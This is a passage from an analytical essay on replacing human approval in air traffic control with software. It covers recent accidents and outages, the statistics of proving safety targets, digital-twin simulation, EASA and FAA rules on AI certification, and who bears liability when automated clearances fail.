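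The jet was approaching runway 1 when the tower controller asked whether its crew could accept runway 33 instead. They agreed, and their new path crossed a helicopter route along the river. The controller warned the helicopter crew about the jet, and they confirmed they could see it, according to Skores in *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC*. The controller then approved visual separation, meaning the helicopter crew would keep clear of the jet by eye.

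The controller expected the crew to have that particular jet in sight. Wilson, the head of the NTSB's air traffic control group, calls this expectation "not valid" in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). Visual separation had worked many times before, so the controller had little reason to question it.

| Person | Decision | Information available | Information missing |
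|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Offered runway 33 and approved visual separation | Both aircraft on a display, and a conflict alert | Whether the helicopter crew were watching the right aircraft |
| Helicopter crew | Took on the task of avoiding the jet | The controller's calls and the view outside at night | The jet's radio calls and part of a late instruction, which another transmission blocked |
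| Jet's crew | Accepted runway 33 | The controller's calls and a traffic warning from TCAS | The helicopter's radio calls |
| Tower supervisor | Let one controller do two jobs | The traffic and the controllers' workload | A procedure for judging the risk |

The case gives some support to the argument about tiredness. The supervisor had been working for more than four hours, which the NTSB thought had probably reduced their alertness. The controller, who was handling both airliners and helicopters, felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. The workload then eased but rose again in the last minute and a half.

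AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable* reports that the tower's conflict alert appeared when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, but the controller did not pass on a safety alert. Such alerts were common at the airport and looked the same whether the danger was slight or severe. TCAS warned the jet's crew of traffic about 20 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for TCAS to order a climb.

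The NTSB's statement of probable cause for this collision is about the air traffic system, although an accident database could easily count the crash as another case of human error. According to Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing the helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to review the routes regularly. It also blamed the system's "overreliance on visual separation" to keep traffic moving. The FAA had plenty of warning. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times.

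Better automation could have interrupted the sequence at several points. Software could have searched those records for dangerous routes. An alert graded by severity could have got the controller's attention sooner. The helicopter wasn't broadcasting its satellite-derived position to nearby aircraft through ADS-B Out, and the jet had no ADS-B In to receive it. According to Flying, the crews would have had more time to react if both systems had been working.

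If a warning had gone straight to the cockpits, the controller would not have had to interpret it and act on it. This is the best argument from the accident for removing a person from part of the chain. Runway status lights similarly warn pilots directly.

A rule against visual separation in such narrow airspace would have helped more than removing an approval, and software could have enforced it. The helicopter crew would still have relied on their eyes if they had not needed the controller's approval for visual separation, and the jet's crew would have flown the same path if they had been unable to refuse runway 33. The controller had already shortened the chain by allowing visual separation, because avoiding the jet then depended mainly on what one crew could see at night.

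Software that controlled both aircraft might have kept them apart without relying on anyone's eyesight. But it would have needed accurate altitudes, and the helicopter's altimeters could be wrong. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists the helicopter's flight above its published altitude as a contributing factor.

### When the equipment fails

On 28 August 2023 the system that prepares flight plans for British controllers stopped working. Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* attributes the failure to an incorrectly formatted flight plan, but Europe's central planning system had already accepted it. The route included two waypoints with the same name, one in France and one in North Dakota. The software could not identify which part of the route crossed British airspace, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup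 then processed the same plan and shut down too.

Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of several hundred. Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024) reports that an engineer on site began checks immediately, but nobody contacted a more senior engineer for 34 minutes. The second engineer had trouble logging in remotely and eventually had to travel to the control centre.

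The 2023 NATS failure affected about 700,000 passengers, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*. Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 of them, and another 95,000 had delays of more than three hours. Staff kept flying safe by accepting much less traffic. Mark Harper, the Transport Secretary at the time, said there had been no safety issues (International Airport Review, *UK Civil Aviation Authority to launch independent review of NATS technical failure*, 2023).

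On 21 September 2026, the day SMART began operating, a communications circuit failed at the Philadelphia facility that controls traffic for Newark. When the system switched to the backup, officials found that a construction crew had cut the cable. The FAA then paused flights in the Northeast, according to the American public broadcaster NPR. Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America* reports about 9,500 delayed or cancelled flights and more than 100 diversions. No commercial flights arrived at Newark for about eight hours.

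A larger outage on 13 November hit all 22 American en-route centres. A Chicago controller reported losing "all frequencies and automation for handoffs and strips", according to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop Due to ‘Extraordinary Circumstances’*. The FAA stopped all departures and let airborne aircraft land. By late afternoon Eastern time, airlines had delayed more than 9,900 flights and cancelled about 900. Together these equal about two-fifths of the 26,284 departures scheduled that day, though the two figures come from different flight trackers. Officials said they would look for a link with SMART, although Arab News' *Flights halted at airports across US* notes that SMART only sends recommendations to the centres.

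Controllers cope much better when they lose automation but can still see the aircraft and talk to pilots. When the automatic handover of flights failed at Denver in September 2025, controllers handed flights over manually, with delays averaging 30 to 45 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 1,800 flights disrupted at Dallas airports due to telecom outage*.

The British failure is the stronger argument for keeping people, because staff could still enter flight plans after the same fault had stopped both the main system and its backup. The American outages don't support either side, since a cut cable can stop both controllers and ground software from working. Aircraft that could keep themselves apart for a while would have depended less on controllers or ground software.

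### Routine, urgent and unforeseen tasks

For routine steps such as copying a height or a route, people probably cause more errors than they prevent. The FAA's working group found that data-entry mistakes and failed cross-checks can send aircraft significantly off their paths. Software can compare two numbers every time. But the group also noted that some holding patterns stored in flight management systems are wrong, and it expects pilots to catch them. Before removing a check like that, a regulator would need to know what else would catch the error.

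When only seconds remain, a person who has to understand a warning and pass it on causes delay. At Reagan National the alert went to one controller doing two jobs, and at Überlingen the controller's late instruction conflicted with a correct order from TCAS. A direct warning or an automatic manoeuvre is better in such cases, provided it is based on reliable data and the crew can recognise a false alarm.

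People are most valuable when something happens that nobody planned for. Sarter and colleagues expect pilots to be needed for the foreseeable future to handle hidden faults in hardware and software. But the United crew saved lives by flying the aircraft, and most evidence on rescues concerns people with direct control of an aircraft or its traffic. We can infer much less from it about the value of someone who only presses "accept". An airline could therefore remove a routine approval and still keep the pilot for emergencies.

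The difficulty, as Bainbridge described, is that skills needed in an emergency fade without routine use. Almost every group that the FAA's working group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in pilots' ability to fly by hand. Few could offer direct evidence, because airlines usually don't collect data on that skill.

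## What must be proved before a person can be removed, and who answers for an accident?

Before software may clear aircraft A to flight level 370 without a controller's approval, a regulator needs evidence that accidents will remain extremely rare. Aviation sets a numerical limit on the accident rate, called a target level of safety. These limits are so low that a trial can't show they are met in any reasonable time, so most of the evidence has to come from analysis and simulation.

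### How rare is rare enough?

American and European guidance for large aircraft allows each type of failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reached this figure by a rough argument. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and failed systems caused roughly a tenth of those. New designs had to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of that limit.

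A 2001 EUROCONTROL requirement allowed air traffic control to contribute directly to at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. That figure covers the whole service, including its controllers, while the aircraft figure covers one kind of failure in one aircraft. The difference between them therefore doesn't mean that aircraft systems have to be 15 times safer than air traffic control.

Control centres usually count their traffic in flights, so an accident rate per flight is easier to compare with that traffic than a rate per hour. If flights last an hour and a half on average, 1.55 accidents per 100 million hours is about 2.3 per 100 million flights, or one in 43 million flights.

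### Why a trial can't prove it

Suppose a control centre wants to show that its software causes fewer than one accident in 10 million flights, which is an easier target than one in 43 million. It runs a trial of n flights and has no accidents. If the true chance of an accident on each flight is p, the chance of such a clean trial is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

In a trial of size n with an accident rate of p, the chance of seeing no accidents falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. A trial with no accidents therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the accident rate is below 3/n. For that limit to be one in 10 million, n must be 30 million.

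Maastricht handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026), so the trial would take more than 16 years of all its traffic. One accident during the trial would raise the number of flights needed to about 47 million, or nearly 26 years of traffic. Testing against the target of one in 43 million would take about 70 years even with no accidents. For an aircraft system, showing fewer than one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

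A shorter trial could miss dangerous software. Software that caused one accident per million flights, ten times the limit, would still have about a one-in-six chance of getting through a year at Maastricht without an accident. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same throughout, so strictly speaking, each significant update restarts the count.

People have not passed such a trial either. An accident-free year at Maastricht shows only that the accident rate is below about one in 610,000. But controllers have a record of handling traffic for decades, which new software lacks.

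Trials can measure less serious failures much sooner. If one loss of separation in 1,000 led to a collision, the centre could meet the target by showing that fewer than one flight in 10,000 loses separation. That would take 30,000 flights without a loss, or six days at Maastricht. The weakness of this method is that the one in 1,000 is an assumption. When a controller misjudges a climb, the controller or a pilot often notices and limits the damage. Software that has lost track of an aircraft might not correct its mistake, so a larger share of its mistakes could end in a collision.

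### What fills the gap

Developers combine several kinds of evidence, and each depends on an assumption that a trial of reasonable length can't fully test.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fault analysis | Combines the failure rates of the parts into a rate for the whole system | Somebody has thought of every important fault |
| Independent backup | Stops a bad clearance from the main program | The backup doesn't make the same mistake |
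| Simulation | Millions of flights, including rare failures | Simulated aircraft, weather and people behave like real ones |
| Shadow operation | Real traffic without risk to it | The software's clearances would have worked if someone had sent them |
| Gradual release | Real consequences on a small scale | Early traffic resembles later traffic |

The second assumption can change the answer most. Suppose the main program sends a clearance that would end in a collision on one flight in 10,000, and a separate program misses one in 1,000 of those. If the two fail independently, one flight in 10 million ends in a collision. Now suppose both programs are wrong for the same reason, such as a false height report, in 1 percent of the bad clearances. The rate rises to about one in 900,000, and it would fall only slightly even if the second program caught every other error.

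Gradual release is sensible because it limits the harm from a fault that the analysis missed. A centre might start with a few flights at night and expand after each period without serious problems. But quiet nights won't show how the software behaves with 40 aircraft and a thunderstorm.

### How good is the simulator?

Project Bluebird gave its agents a trainee controllers' exam in a simulator, and has started to examine the simulator itself. The simulator is a digital twin, a virtual copy of British en-route airspace built from operational data on more than 20 million flights. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) are building an assurance case for it in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. An assurance case is a structured argument in which every claim needs evidence and the assumptions are stated.

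The main claim is that the digital twin is accurate and realistic enough to train and test agents. The argument has four parts, each relying on the one before: the recorded data must match the real world, the virtual airspace must match the data, the predicted flight paths must match those of real aircraft, and the agents must receive and send information correctly. If a data file records "descend now" when the controller said "descend when ready", the simulated aircraft will descend too early even if every later step works perfectly.

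That error does occur in the data. The team measures how long each pilot waited before descending and relabels the clearance accordingly, because listening to every recording would take too long. But a pilot who was simply slow could then look like one who had permission to wait.

The evidence on predicted paths is more detailed. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the team ranked simulated and real flights from the slowest descent to the fastest and found an average gap of about 180 feet a minute. The gap in the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent was 32 seconds. An error of 180 feet a minute would put an aircraft 540 feet from its simulated height after three minutes, more than half the vertical minimum. Real controllers face similar uncertainty, and the twin is meant to reproduce it. But the team has set no pass mark for these gaps and has begun by judging whether the two sets of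 flights look alike. A regulator would want a limit set before the results were known.

The twin is weakest for unusual events, where a controller is hardest to replace. It doesn't yet simulate holding patterns. Nor does it simulate conditional clearances, which have a disproportionately high error rate over the Atlantic. The team also wants to exclude aircraft in emergencies from its data. It uses a large language model to invent traffic for rare situations, and has left storms for future work.

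Keane and colleagues don't yet claim that the twin has passed. Their argument covers accuracy and realism, and they leave safety for later. They also question whether a developer can assess the twin and an agent separately, since the two together may behave in ways that neither test reveals.

The project recently gained access to live operational data, which would allow shadow operation. The twin would then have to detect late data and use weather forecasts instead of the corrected records available afterwards. The team also plans to define the conditions in which the twin's predictions are reliable. An agent could hand control back to a person when those conditions are not met.

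### Learned models and written rules

Certification methods for aircraft software assume engineers write down what a program must do and then trace each requirement to lines of code. This works for a rule such as "never clear an aircraft to a level that another will cross within 5 miles", because an inspector can find the code for that rule and test it at 4.9 and 5.1 miles.

A learned model gets its behaviour from examples. It might predict that A will climb at 1,000 feet a minute because similar aircraft did so on similar days. Its answers are consistent, but nobody can point to the part of a neural network that contains the reason for them. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives an example of how older tests fail. Engineers normally check that their tests have run every part of a program. In a neural network, every input uses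 nearly every part to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage and still show almost nothing about whether the network behaves correctly.

Developers therefore have to justify the data as well as the program. They must show that the training examples cover the conditions the software will meet, test it on data it has not seen, and estimate how much worse it could perform on new cases. The Bluebird team trained its path predictor on flights from July to September 2019, and those flights alone could not show how well it works in January.

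Many systems combine both kinds of software. Hendrickx lists models for Maastricht that learn to predict climb rates and speeds from details such as aircraft type, airline and temperature, while ARGOS follows written requirements about distance and routing. A regulator could examine the requirements with the older methods, but a badly predicted climb rate could still lead to a conflict even if ARGOS followed them.

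### What Europe's regulator is proposing

Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024, aviation rules must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA has to turn those requirements into rules that engineers and inspectors can apply. In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators how it sorts systems into levels, based on how the software and the person share the work. The examples in the table apply those levels to aircraft A.

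| EASA level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Handles information with no link to a decision | Archives old radar tracks by sector |
| 1, assistance | Supports a person's analysis or decision | Proposes that A climb to 370 |
| 2, human-AI teaming | Decides or acts under a person's oversight | Sends the climb while a controller oversees it |
| 3, advanced automation | Acts with little or no intervention by a person at the time | Separates A and B with nobody watching them |

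Removing the controller's approval moves a system roughly from Level 1 to Level 2, and removing supervision as well moves it to Level 3. The Bluebird team places its agents between Levels 2 and 3. EASA divides Level 3 by whether a person can override the software.

EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI on 10 November 2025, which it describes as detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. They cover evidence that the software works, explanations for users, human oversight, ethics and monitoring in service. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal applies to Levels 1 and 2 and to supervised and unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI for later. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it will also limit how critical an AI system's task can be at first, and won't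 allow safety-related systems to keep learning during operation.

These limits exclude much of what software would need to do to replace a controller. The proposal doesn't cover Level 3 systems, and its cap on criticality could also exclude a Level 2 system whose mistakes could cause a collision. For aircraft, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially reject learned components in the two most critical classes, and that a component doesn't qualify for a lower class just because it is part of a larger system.

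The new rules could also apply to some hand-written software. EASA's definition of AI includes expert systems, search and optimisation, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. That could cover both Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which searches for an efficient plan, although neither works like a neural network. In 2023, Maastricht intended to certify ARGOS through the existing process.

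The proposal is not yet law. Consultation ran until February 2026, and a second proposal, connecting the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation, was due in 2026. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the outline of the project, lists the regulations on air traffic management and controllers' licences among those it would amend. The second proposal was not on EASA's online list of proposals at the end of May, and the September paper still mentioned only the first.

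In June, EASA published a draft of its final planned concept paper on AI, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft explores Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. A concept paper is guidance, so a developer can use it to prepare evidence, but it doesn't entitle them to approval. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2, or at Level 3 with a human override, before 2035. If he is right, software that counts as AI under these rules is at least eight years away from sending clearances without human approval in Europe.

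### The American route and a joint standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, starts from individual products. The agency uses existing certification methods wherever they work and settles new problems case by case. It begins with models that have finished learning and with tasks where an error does little harm. Designers remain responsible, and the FAA warns against treating AI as if it were a person who could be held responsible.

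The first case resembles aircraft A's climb. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising level to the pilot. The FAA put it in a low-criticality class because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the company and the agency agreed on what evidence would be enough. This was a good way to start, but it provides little precedent for removing a person, because the software needed less proof on account of the pilot's decision.

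EASA's method gives developers a clearer idea of what they must show, while the FAA tests its requirements on real products before applying them generally. The difference may matter less than it seems for software that replaces a controller, because both regulators want experience with minor tasks first.

Manufacturers would prefer one set of methods. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE International have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Their standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, covers the development of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists it as under development. EUROCAE plans a separate study, due in June 2027, of what the standard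 lacks for reinforcement learning.

### Who pays for an accident now?

Passengers' families normally claim from the airline first. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, the airline must pay proven damages up to about $200,000 per passenger regardless of fault. It can avoid paying more by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely responsible. The airline can then try to recover what it paid from the control centre, a manufacturer or anyone else who contributed.

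For controllers and pilots, the usual question is whether they were negligent, meaning they failed to take the care a reasonable person in that job would have taken. The employer or the state normally pays the damages. In December 2025 the American government admitted liability for the collision near Reagan National Airport. In its court filing, the government cited the controller's use of visual separation and the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet.

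Under product liability, the victim has to show that a product was defective, broadly that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless. A new European directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets a court presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which could help a family whose claim involves a neural network that nobody can fully explain.

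### What changes when nobody approves?

Suppose software clears aircraft A to climb to flight level 370, where it collides with a third aircraft. A court's questions would depend on whether a person had to approve the climb.

| Who | If a controller and a pilot approved the climb | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Should a careful controller have noticed the third aircraft? | Did the controller supervise properly, if that was the job? |
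| Pilot | Should the crew have refused? | Did a pilot on board miss a chance to step in? |
| Control centre | Did its staff take care, and did it train and roster them well? | Did it test, limit and monitor the software well enough? |
| Software company | Was the proposal defective, and did the approval break the link to the harm? | Was the clearance defective? |

Maastricht commissioned a legal study of ARGOS with support from Deep Blue, an Italian consultancy. In Hendrickx's summary, claims shift from operators to organisations and producers, and the grounds shift from negligence to defectiveness. The 737 MAX crashes followed this pattern. The pilots' actions drew much criticism, but in 2021 Boeing accepted sole liability for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

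The shift would probably be incomplete for air traffic control. A control centre chooses where to use the software and how much traffic to accept, so it could still be negligent. If it wrote the software itself, it might also be liable as the producer. The software company would argue that the centre entered the wrong data or ignored a warning.

Software that meets a target of at most one accident in 10 million flights will eventually cause one. The company could then argue that the software performed as the regulator had agreed, and the victims' families could respond that no passenger expects to be cleared into the path of another aircraft. Meeting the target would help the company's case but shouldn't settle it, because a court has to judge one clearance, not the average rate the regulator approved. The UK Law Commission is examining liability as part of its work on autonomous flight.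 EASA tells regulators to ask who remains responsible under advanced automation but doesn't answer the question.

### Is the approver there to take the blame?

Some critics say companies keep a person in the approval process mainly so that someone else is responsible when the software fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

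Front-line workers in badly designed systems have taken the blame for accidents. After two airliners collided near Zagreb in 1976, killing 176 people, a Yugoslav court convicted only the controller Gradimir Tasić, who had been working an overloaded sector without enough help. He served more than two years in prison. The closest case to a nominal supervisor is the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. The driver, whose job was to watch and take over, later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

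After Überlingen, however, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including three managers, of negligent homicide. The controller on duty never stood trial because a bereaved father had killed him in 2004. Governments, companies and their insurers also pay most of the compensation after such accidents. An approver can lose a career or go to prison but rarely pays the families, so keeping a human approver gives governments and companies little protection from the largest costs.

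The charge also gets the order of events wrong for controllers and pilots, who were approving clearances long before software proposed any. Many of them want to keep the responsibility. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and have full oversight. That demand makes sense only if people actually have that oversight.

Easier certification is a more likely motive for keeping a nominal approver. EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Collins's network needed less proof because a pilot had the final decision. A company therefore has a reason to present its software as advisory even when users accept nearly all of its proposals. EASA's condition should prevent this, since a controller who takes five seconds to press "accept" has not fully verified the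 output. The agency also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic when things go wrong.

Intent is hard to prove, but a control centre can measure whether its approvers have a real chance to stop an error. It can record how long they get for each proposal, whether they can see the data behind it, and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch. Controllers' contracts should commit the centre in advance to accepting responsibility for any bad proposal that most qualified controllers would have approved in the same few seconds.
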